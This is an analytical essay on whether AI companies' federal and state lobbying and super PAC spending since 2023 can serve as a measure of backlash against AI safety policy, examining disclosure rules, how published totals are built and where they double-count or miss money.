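# AI industry lobbying and super PAC spending since 2023 as a measure of backlash against AI safety policy

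## What would a backlash indicator have to measure?

AI safety advocates campaign for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They usually want the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let outsiders audit them. AI companies and their investors have become large political spenders in the United States. They pay lobbyists in Washington and the state capitals, and since August 2025 some have also funded super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Based on figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), the two main networks of AI super PACs spent well over $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

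Some people who try to estimate the value of AI safety advocacy want to use the industry's political spending to gauge the backlash that advocacy provokes. A funder deciding whether to support a campaign for an incident-reporting law, for example, can estimate how much a dollar raises the chance that the law passes and what the law would be worth. She should then subtract something because the campaign may also rouse opponents who weaken this law or block the next one. People who work on AI risk disagree about how much to subtract. Some suspect that much past policy work has backfired, including US chip export controls, which they blame for feeding an arms race with China. Others think advocates can be confident that their best policies do more good than harm. Disclosed spending looks as if it could settle the disagreement, since it is public, measured in dollars and usually already totaled.

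### Definitions

Backlash is organised opposition that would have been smaller or absent without the advocacy it opposes. Measuring it therefore means comparing actual opposition with the opposition that would have existed without that advocacy, which nobody can observe. The opposition term is the amount that a cost-effectiveness estimate subtracts for backlash.

To estimate the opposition term from political spending, the funder needs the attributable share, which is the part of measured opposition spending that would not have happened without safety advocacy. Suppose AI companies spend $100 million on politics in a year, but would have spent $80 million of it anyway to win government contracts, shape copyright law and get data centres connected to the grid. The $80 million is the commercial baseline, and the remaining $20 million is the attributable share. A funder who counts the full $100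 million overstates the backlash fivefold. The $20 million still isn't the opposition term, because a dollar spent against a bill doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a dollar spent for it.

A backlash indicator would have to separate opposition to a rule from opposition that the rule's advocates caused. A company can fight a rule because of what it would cost, whoever proposed it. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, mostly concerns discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Business groups would have had reasons to lobby against it even if nobody had ever campaigned about catastrophic risk, so safety advocates did not provoke that spending.

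Other spending targets the advocates themselves. Leading the Future is the AI industry's main super PAC network, and its chief funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), the network's stated mission is to oppose policies that stifle innovation and "those who support that agenda". A Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June 2026 comes close to a natural experiment on this point. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Super PACs with ties to OpenAI's investors spent millions to defeat him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act but did not attract the same attacks.

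If the spending had depended only on the rule, both men should have been targets. But Bores was the act's architect, and opponents can frighten legislators by targeting only one sponsor. Molly White, an independent researcher quoted by WYSU, thinks a major aim of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. The contrast between the two men is decent evidence that prominent advocates attract opposition spending, but it doesn't show how much the same donors would have spent on other races if Bores had stayed out.

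An in-between case is a bill that exists only because safety advocates drafted it and found a sponsor, so opposition to it is backlash under the definition above. But our funder may already have counted that opposition. If she estimated the bill's chance of passing from the fate of similar bills, her estimate already reflects the opposition those bills faced, and subtracting it again would be a mistake. She still has to subtract the effects that spill over beyond the bill, such as a standing committee that goes on to fight other bills, or legislators in other states who drop the subject because they saw what happened to Bores.

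### Three channels for political money

The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) sets out the rules for registered lobbying, which consists of contacts with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials, and the preparation for those contacts. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. A person counts as a client's lobbyist only if he or she contacts officials more than once and spends at least 20 percent of the time given to that client over three months on lobbying. Registered firms and employers must report to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House within 20 days of the end of each quarter. They list the issues, the chambers and agencies they contacted and the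 lobbyists' names, and give a good-faith estimate of the quarter's total, rounded to the nearest $10,000 and not divided by issue. Under the standard method, this total leaves out media fees for advertisements that urge citizens to contact Congress. Companies and trade associations may use definitions from tax law instead, but then they may not subtract their spending on state or grassroots lobbying, so two companies' totals can cover different things.

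Super PACs date from two court rulings in early 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. They may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies, unions and other committees, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. They spend the money on independent expenditures, which are mostly advertisements that openly call for a candidate's election or defeat. Federal contractors may not contribute, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. This could matter for AI companies that sell to the government, although their executives can still give their own money. Super PACs name their donors in regular reports, which are monthly or quarterly in election years according to a law firm's guide, *PAC Compliance*. Up to the twentieth day before an election, they must also report within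 48 hours once their spending on it reaches $10,000. After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the Commission's *24-hour reports*. These 48-hour and 24-hour reports list the payee, the amount, the kind of advertisement and the candidate supported or opposed, but super PACs don't have to give a policy reason. The same spending appears again in the next regular report, so an analyst who adds the two sets of filings together counts it twice.

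A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a "social welfare" organisation, named after a section of the US tax code. It may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. It generally files one return a year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, so its election-year spending may not become public until long after the election. Since May 2020 it has had to tell the IRS the size of large gifts but not who gave them, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020). If it buys independent expenditures, it must also report them to the FEC and name some of its donors. How many it must name is disputed. In *Citizens for Responsibility & Ethics in Washington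 v. Federal Election Commission* (2020), the D.C. Circuit found that the FEC had required too few names. An advertisement that praises AI and mentions no candidate does not trigger these FEC requirements. When a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit, but the nonprofit's own donors may remain undisclosed.

The public knows that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a pro-regulation nonprofit, because Anthropic announced the gift in February 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. An indicator based only on super PAC filings would miss the entire gift.

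### The events

Arguments about what provoked the spending lean on a handful of dates.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on safety plans for the largest AI models.
- July 2025: The US Senate strips a moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill.
- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on safety frameworks and incident reports.
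- December 2025: President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- 3 November 2026: Voters elect a new Congress in the midterms.

The moratorium was an attempt at preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, and the executive order pursued a similar end by other means. Leading the Future cannot have been a reaction to Hochul's signature, which came four months later, but it could have been a reaction to the bill, which New York's legislature had passed in June 2025. In general, signing dates are a weak test of what companies were reacting to, because companies see a law coming well before a governor signs it.

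### Three tests

A funder can treat a spending figure as a measure of backlash only if it covers most of the relevant money, separates safety-driven from commercial spending, and varies with policy outcomes.

Federal lobbying reports are fairly reliable within their limits, but they cover only part of what a backlash indicator would have to measure. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, checked a sample of 101 reports and estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. But the law does not require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether filers reported all their activity. The reports also leave out much state lobbying and most advertising to the public. Meta has funded super PACs that aim to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and committees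 that work only on state races generally file with state agencies.

The gap between visible and total spending probably changes in size, so the two may not rise and fall together. Political groups change channels when attention becomes unwelcome, and they set up new committees. Sledge notes that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC moved its spending out of public view this year. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a late effort to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) attributes $4.8 million for the same effort to Building the Future, a new super PAC with close links to Leading the Future. An analyst who searches the filings for one committee's name may get a different total from one who follows the ties between committees.

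Separating safety-driven from commercial spending is harder, because the filings weren't designed for it. A company that lobbies on chip exports, copyright and AI safety in the same quarter reports one total for all of them. Super PAC filings list the candidate but not the motive for the spending, and the choice of candidate often reveals little, since NDTV Profit describes many of those Leading the Future backed as having little record on AI. Adding up all AI political spending would be a cruder mistake, because it would count safety advocates' allies among their opponents. Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, against at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Anthropic, which has called for more regulation, also files lobbying reports.

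The figure tracks policy outcomes only if heavier opposition spending goes with worse results for safety policy, meaning bills that fail, are cut back or never get a sponsor. Otherwise the funder has no good reason to subtract that spending. Election results are a poor substitute for evidence about policy. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed won, but many of them were running in safe seats, and Sledge, writing days before the vote, found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates they backed could do badly when the general election was in doubt, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Even Bores's defeat is hard to interpret, because the advertisements seem mainly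 to have made him better known, he came second, and the seat went to another co-sponsor of the law he was attacked for.

Companies have the most reason to spend where a safety bill looks likely to pass, so heavy spending may coincide with victories for the bill's advocates even if it makes those victories less likely. Companies may also spend little where legislators are already too nervous to introduce a bill. A fair test would have to compare bills that had similar chances of passing before the spending began, and people can only estimate those chances.

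## How much is spent on federal AI lobbying, and how are the totals built?

Companies don't have to report what they spend on lobbying about AI, so every published total is an analyst's estimate, and the estimates vary widely. The $130 million record for 2025 is what outside lobbying firms earned from clients whose reports mentioned AI or one of about thirty related terms. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, put the 2023 total at $957 million, which covers everything that organisations active on AI spent on lobbying that year, whatever the subject. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) repeats that figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported about $14 million for the first nine months of 2026. All of these figures come from the same quarterly form.

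### What a lobbying report contains

A lobbying firm files one report per client each quarter, and a company with its own lobbyists files one for itself. On the first page, a firm enters its income from the client and leaves expenses blank, while a company enters its expenses and leaves income blank. For example, one firm's report for the third quarter of 2025 lists $40,000 in income (US Senate, 2025), and Anthropic's own report for the first quarter of 2026 lists $1,560,000 in expenses.

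A company must also report which accounting method it uses. Anthropic uses Method A, which follows the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions, and Nvidia uses Method C, which follows the tax rules for businesses. Nvidia's total may therefore include state lobbying and appeals to the public that Anthropic's leaves out.

Later pages list the issues, with no space for dollar amounts. For each issue, the filer picks a code from a fixed list of broad areas such as taxes, trade, defence and health. The list has no code for AI, so filers choose another area and mention AI in a free-text box for specific issues.

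For example, Nvidia's report for the fourth quarter of 2025, as reproduced by the financial data site Quiver Quantitative, gives a single total of $1.44 million. The text under it covers AI, a chip security bill, the annual defence bill, export controls, quantum computing, energy, competition policy and workforce development. Outsiders can't tell whether AI rules took up most of that money or almost none of it. Congress.wiki, a site that profiles lobbying clients, estimates spending on each issue by dividing a filing's total evenly among its issues, but a filer could raise the apparent spending on a subject by entering it twice.

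The federal lobbying disclosure form doesn't record which side of an issue the filer took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. OpenAI's report for the third quarter of 2026 lists AI safety oversight among its issues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), but the entry doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted more oversight, less, or a different kind. Some AI entries have nothing to do with regulation. In one report for early 2026, the whole description of an issue filed under "government issues" is "Engaging with a new custom AI platform."

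Rounding to the nearest $10,000 matters little by comparison. It can misstate a $20,000 fee by a quarter, but the errors mostly cancel over many reports. OpenSecrets counted more than 3,500 reports mentioning AI in 2025, according to its analysis republished in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, so the total would probably be wrong by a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

Amended reports can lead to double counting. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later corrected it to $920,000. Legilist, a site that copies the filings, lists both reports, so adding up every row for that year gives $4.04 million instead of the correct $3.13 million. Similarly, Nvidia's $1.44 million appears as $1.46 million in a second Quiver Quantitative notice for the same quarter. Late reports also change the totals. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends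 More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), from the political reform group Issue One, first appeared without the second-quarter report of TikTok's US business, which added $740,000. It now gives a total of $41.8 million for 11 technology companies and their main trade associations. The subheading gives the period as April through June, but the text gives January through June, which is the period that fits $230,000 a day.

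### Counting people

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted lobbyists rather than dollars. They searched House filings from 2020 through 2025 for AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. They found 1,332 people who lobbied on at least one of these subjects in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025. These people made up 11 percent of all federal lobbyists in 2022 and 26 percent in 2025.

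A lobbyist enters this count by mentioning AI once in a year, even in a long list of other work, so the count can rise without any new lobbying. The totals for the whole profession suggest that much of the growth is of this kind. Between 2022 and 2025 the number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238, while the number of federal lobbyists on all subjects rose by only 1,036. More than half of the increase must therefore come from lobbyists who added AI to their existing work, or from new AI lobbyists who replaced people working on other subjects. Defence contractors often added AI to existing work. Lockheed Martin, for instance, listed AI in the same line of its filing as hypersonic missiles and the F-35. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that "every client has AI embedded now."

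Tanglis and O'Grady prefer to count lobbyist-client pairs, because someone hired by five companies is arguably doing more AI lobbying than someone hired by one. They found 1,672 pairs in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025, an increase of 265 percent, while the number of individual lobbyists rose 168 percent. That works out to an average of about 1.3 AI clients per AI lobbyist in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025.

Pairs capture something a headcount misses, but they don't track money or interest in AI very well. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Amazon or Google. Nvidia had 28, the same as Walmart. A pair may represent months of work on one bill or just a name on a list.

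Growth in the number of lobbyists mentioning AI has also slowed, from 66 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. I don't read this as a loss of industry interest, since fees kept rising. With a quarter of all lobbyists already mentioning AI, most of those who had an easy reason to add it have done so.

### Counting organisations

OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations that lobbied on AI in 2025. For 2023, it counted about 450, while Cheng and Tanglis, writing for Public Citizen, found 566. The two 2023 counts differ mainly because of the search terms used.

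Cheng and Tanglis searched for "artificial intelligence", "(AI)", "autonomous" and "facial recognition", then removed false matches by hand. Their list therefore includes carmakers and transport companies that lobbied on self-driving vehicles without necessarily mentioning AI. OpenSecrets appears to count only organisations whose reports mention AI itself. That would explain why the two counts were further apart before ChatGPT, when companies lobbied on self-driving cars but seldom wrote "AI" in a filing. OpenSecrets counted 774 organisations in 2025, 423 percent more than in 2020, which implies about 148 in 2020. Cheng and Tanglis found 297 for that year, about twice as many. By 2023 their count was only about 25 percent higher than that of OpenSecrets.

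The choice of search terms also changes the growth rate. OpenSecrets found that the number of clients roughly tripled in 2023, while under Public Citizen's broader definition it roughly doubled, from 272 to 566. The broader search starts from a larger base, so the same number of new clients is a smaller percentage increase. An analyst who measures backlash by growth since 2022 therefore gets a much larger figure from the narrow definition, even though the opposition is the same.

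Public Citizen has revised its figures too. Its count of people who lobbied on AI in 2023 rose from 2,136 in the 2024 report to 2,210 in the 2026 report because Tanglis and O'Grady added data centres to the search. They also merged some subsidiaries into their parent companies, such as Waymo into Google, which lowers the client count. By this newer method, the number of clients rose from just over 300 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2025, well above the 774 that OpenSecrets found.

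The Financial Times found that more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). That was about the same as in the first half of 2024 and almost double the number in the first half of 2023. Half-year counts aren't comparable with full-year counts, which also include organisations that first mention AI in the second half of the year.

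### Adding up fees

Bloomberg Government calculated the $130 million total for 2025 by adding up the income that outside lobbying firms reported from clients for AI-related work. The firms earned $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. They have earned nearly $300 million since the start of 2023 and almost $420 million since 2019. That leaves about $120 million for 2019 through 2022, or $30 million a year, so the 2025 total is a little over four times the average before ChatGPT had any effect.

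The total overcounts AI lobbying in some ways and undercounts it in others. The search terms include "GPU", "internet of things", "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses", which catch plenty of lobbying that has nothing to do with AI rules. When a report covers several issues, some of the fee may have paid for work on the others, as Bloomberg Government acknowledges. The total also leaves out companies' own reports, and so all spending on in-house lobbyists, which is most of the money for a company like Meta. There's no reason to expect the overcount and the undercount to cancel, and nobody has published an estimate of either.

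Bloomberg Government's total also includes groups on opposing sides of AI policy. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The American Society of Composers, Authors, and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. AI safety advocates also appear in the filings. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, describes lobbying reports by Kyle House Group for Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy whose goals include the safety of transformative AI. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 18 percent of the lobbyist-client pairs in 2025 belonged to unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients, so the totals may include a funder's own grantees.

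### What the companies report

Company reports are a better starting point for a funder, because each total belongs to a known organisation with a known position.

The annual figures below are in millions of dollars. OpenAI's totals are sums of its quarterly filings, as listed by Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier. They come to $1.76 million for 2024, matching PowerMap (2026), another anonymous site, and $2.99 million for 2025, consistent with the "nearly $3 million" in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Anthropic's 2025 total is the sum of the filings on Legilist, and Nvidia's figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

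| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.76 | 2.99 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 to 0.28 | 0.72 | 3.13 |
| Nvidia | – | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| Meta | 19.2 | – | 26.29 (year uncertain) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | 0.12 (third quarter only) | about 0.3 (outside firms only) | 1.0 (outside firms only) |

Some of these figures are uncertain. PowerMap lists $280,000 for Anthropic in 2023, while the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives $210,000. Meta's $26.29 million also comes from PowerMap, which lists it under 2024, though it may well belong to 2025. Andreessen Horowitz first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent $120,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its later figures come from Bloomberg Government and cover only outside firms, so they may considerably understate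 its spending.

The 2026 figures, again in millions, come from the companies' own reports.

| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 5.64 |
| Nvidia | 1.29 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 4.69 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 | 3.75 |

Meta's quarterly figures come from Fortune (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The second-quarter figures for the other companies match those in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). OpenAI's first-quarter figure comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, and the third-quarter figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI come from Infobae, an Argentine news site.

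Meta spends by far the most, but its spending has grown by the smallest percentage. It spent $5.1 million in the third quarter of 2023 and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, a rise of 16 percent. Anthropic went from at least $50,000 to $2.11 million over the same period. Google and Microsoft have also grown slowly, from $3 million and $2.3 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $3.57 million and $2.69 million in the second quarter of 2026. Adding Meta's $19 million to the AI companies' totals therefore gives a large number that is probably mostly baseline commercial lobbying.

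Anthropic has outspent OpenAI in every quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described the first quarter as a record for both companies. Anthropic's $5.64 million is 40 percent of the three AI companies' total for the nine months. A funder can't count that money as opposition to AI safety policy, because Anthropic supports stricter rules. But not all of it went toward safety rules, since Anthropic also lobbied on export controls, energy and its dispute with the Pentagon.

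Counting different parts of a company can change its lobbying total as much as three years of growth. Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, Google's parent, in the second quarter of 2026, while Axios reports $3.57 million for Google. Issue One probably isn't adding outside firms' fees, because its figure for Meta matches Meta's own. The extra $1.7 million was more likely spent by other parts of Alphabet.

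### Why POGO's total is higher

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. The companies themselves reported $1.53 million, $2.11 million and $2.15 million, a total of $5.79 million. The Verge also worked from the filings and got nearly $6 million, according to UA.News. So POGO's total is either about $1.7 million too high or includes something the other counts don't.

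Accounting methods can't explain the gap between POGO's $7.5 million and the $5.79 million sum of the three companies' reported figures, although Infobae blamed them. Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's, which makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with Anthropic's. But each company applies its method before filing, so the difference in methods doesn't change the sum of the reported figures. To get $7.5 million by changing methods, POGO would have had to convert Nvidia's figure or the others', and the reports don't contain the information for that.

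More likely, POGO counted outside firms' fees twice. A company with its own lobbyists must report its total lobbying expenses, which should include what it pays to outside firms. Each outside firm also reports the same money as income. The Nickles Group, for example, reported $320,000 from Nvidia over four filings, according to Congress.wiki's page on Nvidia. When an $80,000 report for the third quarter of 2025 appeared, Quiver Quantitative announced it as $80,000 of Nvidia lobbying, in the same format it uses for Nvidia's own reports. Anyone who searches by client and adds up the results counts that money twice.

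The size of the gap fits this explanation. POGO's growth rate implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, against $4.42 million in the companies' own reports. The gap is again about $1.7 million, even though the companies' reported spending rose by almost a third between the two quarters. Outside firms usually work for fixed retainers, so their fees would stay roughly level.

Infobae's Nvidia totals also appear to include a steady stream of outside fees. Infobae puts Nvidia's spending at $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, while Nvidia's own reports come to $4.69 million. The difference is $1.35 million, or an average of $450,000 a quarter. Infobae also has Nvidia's spending growing 53.5 percent from the second quarter to the third, compared with 72 percent in Nvidia's own reports. Adding about $430,000 to each of those quarters in Nvidia's reports would lower the growth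 to 53.5 percent, and that amount is close to the $450,000 average difference.

The figures for the other two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, show the same pattern. The Washington Examiner puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million and $1.1 million in the last two quarters of 2025, while Anthropic reported $1.01 million and $840,000. The gap grew from $170,000 to $260,000 in the quarter when Anthropic hired two more lobbying firms, Fierce Government Relations and Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. For OpenAI, PYMNTS cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, while OpenAI's own reports total $1.18 million. Ithildin openly adds the $1.94 million in fees that three outside firms reported to the $5.01 million that OpenAI reported through 2025, and calls the result, about $6.95 million, a grand total.

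These examples account for only about $1 million of the $1.7 million, with $450,000 a quarter for Nvidia, $260,000 for Anthropic and $310,000 for OpenAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are old, and Anthropic added at least one more firm, Avenue Solutions, in January 2026, so the fees have probably grown since. I think double counting explains most of the gap and perhaps all of it. Adding up the third-quarter reports of every firm that lists one of the three companies as a client would show how much it explains.

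If this is right, POGO's total for the longer period has the same problem. POGO puts the three companies' spending since the beginning of 2024 at about $37 million, but their own reports add up to about $28 million. Spending still rises after the correction, and its recent growth is faster because the steady outside fees no longer dilute it. But an analyst who multiplies POGO's total by an estimate of harm per dollar would overstate the harm by almost a third, even before considering motive.

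### What escapes disclosure

A company can spend a lot on influence without contacting officials or preparing to do so. Ian Kalin, who runs a defence AI company called TurbineOne, told Bloomberg Government that he works with Forbes Tate Partners on AI messaging strategy. Forbes Tate was among the top 20 lobbying firms by AI revenue in 2025, but it isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so those fees don't appear in lobbying disclosures. Fees for advisers who never contact officials, and for public relations firms that try to influence journalists and voters, can also go unreported. Bloomberg Government concludes that the full sum is impossible to quantify.

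Some of the most valuable advocacy for AI companies takes place before energy regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the wholesale power markets that data centres depend on, and market operators settle many details in meetings with interested companies. Tanglis and O'Grady report that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, takes part in those meetings at PJM Interconnection, which runs the power market in all or part of 13 states and Washington DC. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the commission, represents the coalition there. None of this appears in lobbying data. A company that registers its energy lobbying may also write only "energy infrastructure", which a search for data centres misses.

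Companies also pay other organisations to lobby. A shareholder proposal published by the investor coalition ICCR criticises Nvidia for listing four trade associations it supported in 2025 without disclosing how much of its payments to them went to lobbying. Nvidia also doesn't disclose such payments to social welfare groups. The proposal treats state lobbying as separate from Nvidia's federal total, which may be wrong, because Method C doesn't let a company exclude it. Industry bodies can stay out of the reports by not doing registered lobbying. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, Axios reported that the group did not plan to lobby.

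Executives' meetings with officials also add little to the totals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump several times in 2025. Trump relaxed a ban on sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to China in July and lifted it in December. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the ban's cost to the company at an estimated $50 billion in sales. If Huang's meetings counted as lobbying, they would have added only a few hours of his salary and some travel to the $4.9 million Nvidia reported.

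## What do state lobbying records show in the fights over AI bills?

AI safety advocates have won their main laws in the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both impose duties on developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems, while Congress has passed no equivalent. State lobbying records can be easier to interpret than federal ones. Federal filings don't show which side a company took, but California's legislative staff publish bill analyses that name supporters and opponents. An analyst can therefore often match a filer to its position, though matching its spending to a particular bill is much harder.

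### What filers must disclose

In California, an organisation that employs lobbyists reports its total spending every quarter and lists the bills it worked on. It doesn't have to report how much it spent on each bill, according to CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state government. It also doesn't have to disclose which offices its lobbyists visited or which lobbyist worked on which bill (CalMatters, 2025).

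Lobbying totals can mislead when they aren't broken down by issue. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric spent $2.86 million on lobbying in California between April and June 2026, while legislators were debating seven bills on data centres. It appeared to be the biggest spender in that fight until a spokesperson said that less than 5 percent of the money, or about $143,000, went to data centre issues, according to KPBS's *The data center backlash is here* (2026). The company volunteered that figure, and nobody outside it can check it.

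California's totals include payments for advertising campaigns, which the standard federal method leaves out, but some money appears in them twice. When a company pays a trade group to campaign, the company reports the payment and the trade group reports spending it, and CalMatters found no way to remove the duplicates from the state's data. Capitol Weekly's *Special interests spent nearly $530 million on lobbying firms this cycle* (2026) instead uses the forms that lobbying firms file, but those leave out in-house lobbyists.

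New York has better checks. Lobbyists there report every two months and their clients every six, and the state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government compares the two. For 2025 it found $23.47 million in mismatches and resolved 92.4 percent of them, according to its report *For Fourth Consecutive Year, Lobbying Spending Reaches New High*. Filers must itemise advertising, and the commission's summaries separate lobbyists' pay from other expenses. For example, a group backed by Uber reported spending $12.7 million in the first half of 2026 to promote changes to insurance law, of which $12.6 million went on expenses such as marketing, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). The commission also ranks the most-lobbied bills, and most of the top ten in its *Preliminary Total Lobbying Spending for March-April* (2026) were budget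 bills.

Other states require less detail. In Texas, lobbyists report their pay from each client only as a range. Even exact totals would be a misleading measure of backlash in a state like Illinois, where Anthropic and OpenAI have backed opposing bills on liability for AI disasters, according to Fortune.

### California's $39 million

Big Tech spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters (2026). The analysis, republished by Piedmont Exedra as *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), covers large companies focused on AI or cryptocurrency. The total includes campaign contributions, lobbying, and "behested payments", which are donations to nonprofits at the request of an elected official.

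Lobbying by Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Andreessen Horowitz makes up about $9 million of the $39 million total. Meta alone accounts for nearly $30 million of the total, mostly because it gave more than $25 million to 44 political committees. One of these, which Meta had just created to support candidates who favour fewer AI rules, received $20 million. Another, California Leads, received $5 million each from Meta and Google and still had more than $9.5 million in the bank at the end of the year.

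Much of the $39 million was therefore a reserve for the 2026 elections. Adding it to the committees' 2026 spending would double-count money that the company gave and the committees then spent. By October 2026, technology interests had supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races, according to CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026).

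Oil and gas companies spent about as much in 2025: almost $34 million on lobbying and $5.3 million on campaign contributions. A large industry that California regulates heavily can evidently spend this much in a year for reasons unrelated to AI safety advocacy.

The table gives lobbying in California alone, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 11.2 (first nine months) | more than 3.5 |
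| Meta | almost 0.37 (third quarter only) | at least 4.6 |
| OpenAI | almost 0.14 | more than 0.155 |
| Anthropic | none reported | more than 0.2 |

Published figures for Meta's lobbying spending in early 2025 differ. ArcaMax (2025) reports $219,800 for the first six months, while PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills* cites a Politico figure of $518,000 for the spring alone. On either figure, Meta spent most of its 2025 total in the second half of the year, when bills on AI transparency, children's chatbots and warning labels for social media were nearing the governor's desk. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had reasons to care about each of them.

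OpenAI and Anthropic together spent less than a tenth as much as Meta in 2025, although frontier-model laws affect them most directly.

### Google's record quarter

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, more than any organisation had spent in a single quarter in the previous decade. In those months, the legislature and then Governor Newsom considered SB 1047, a bill on safety testing for large AI models. Google opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September. The spike in spending came when one would expect a backlash against the bill.

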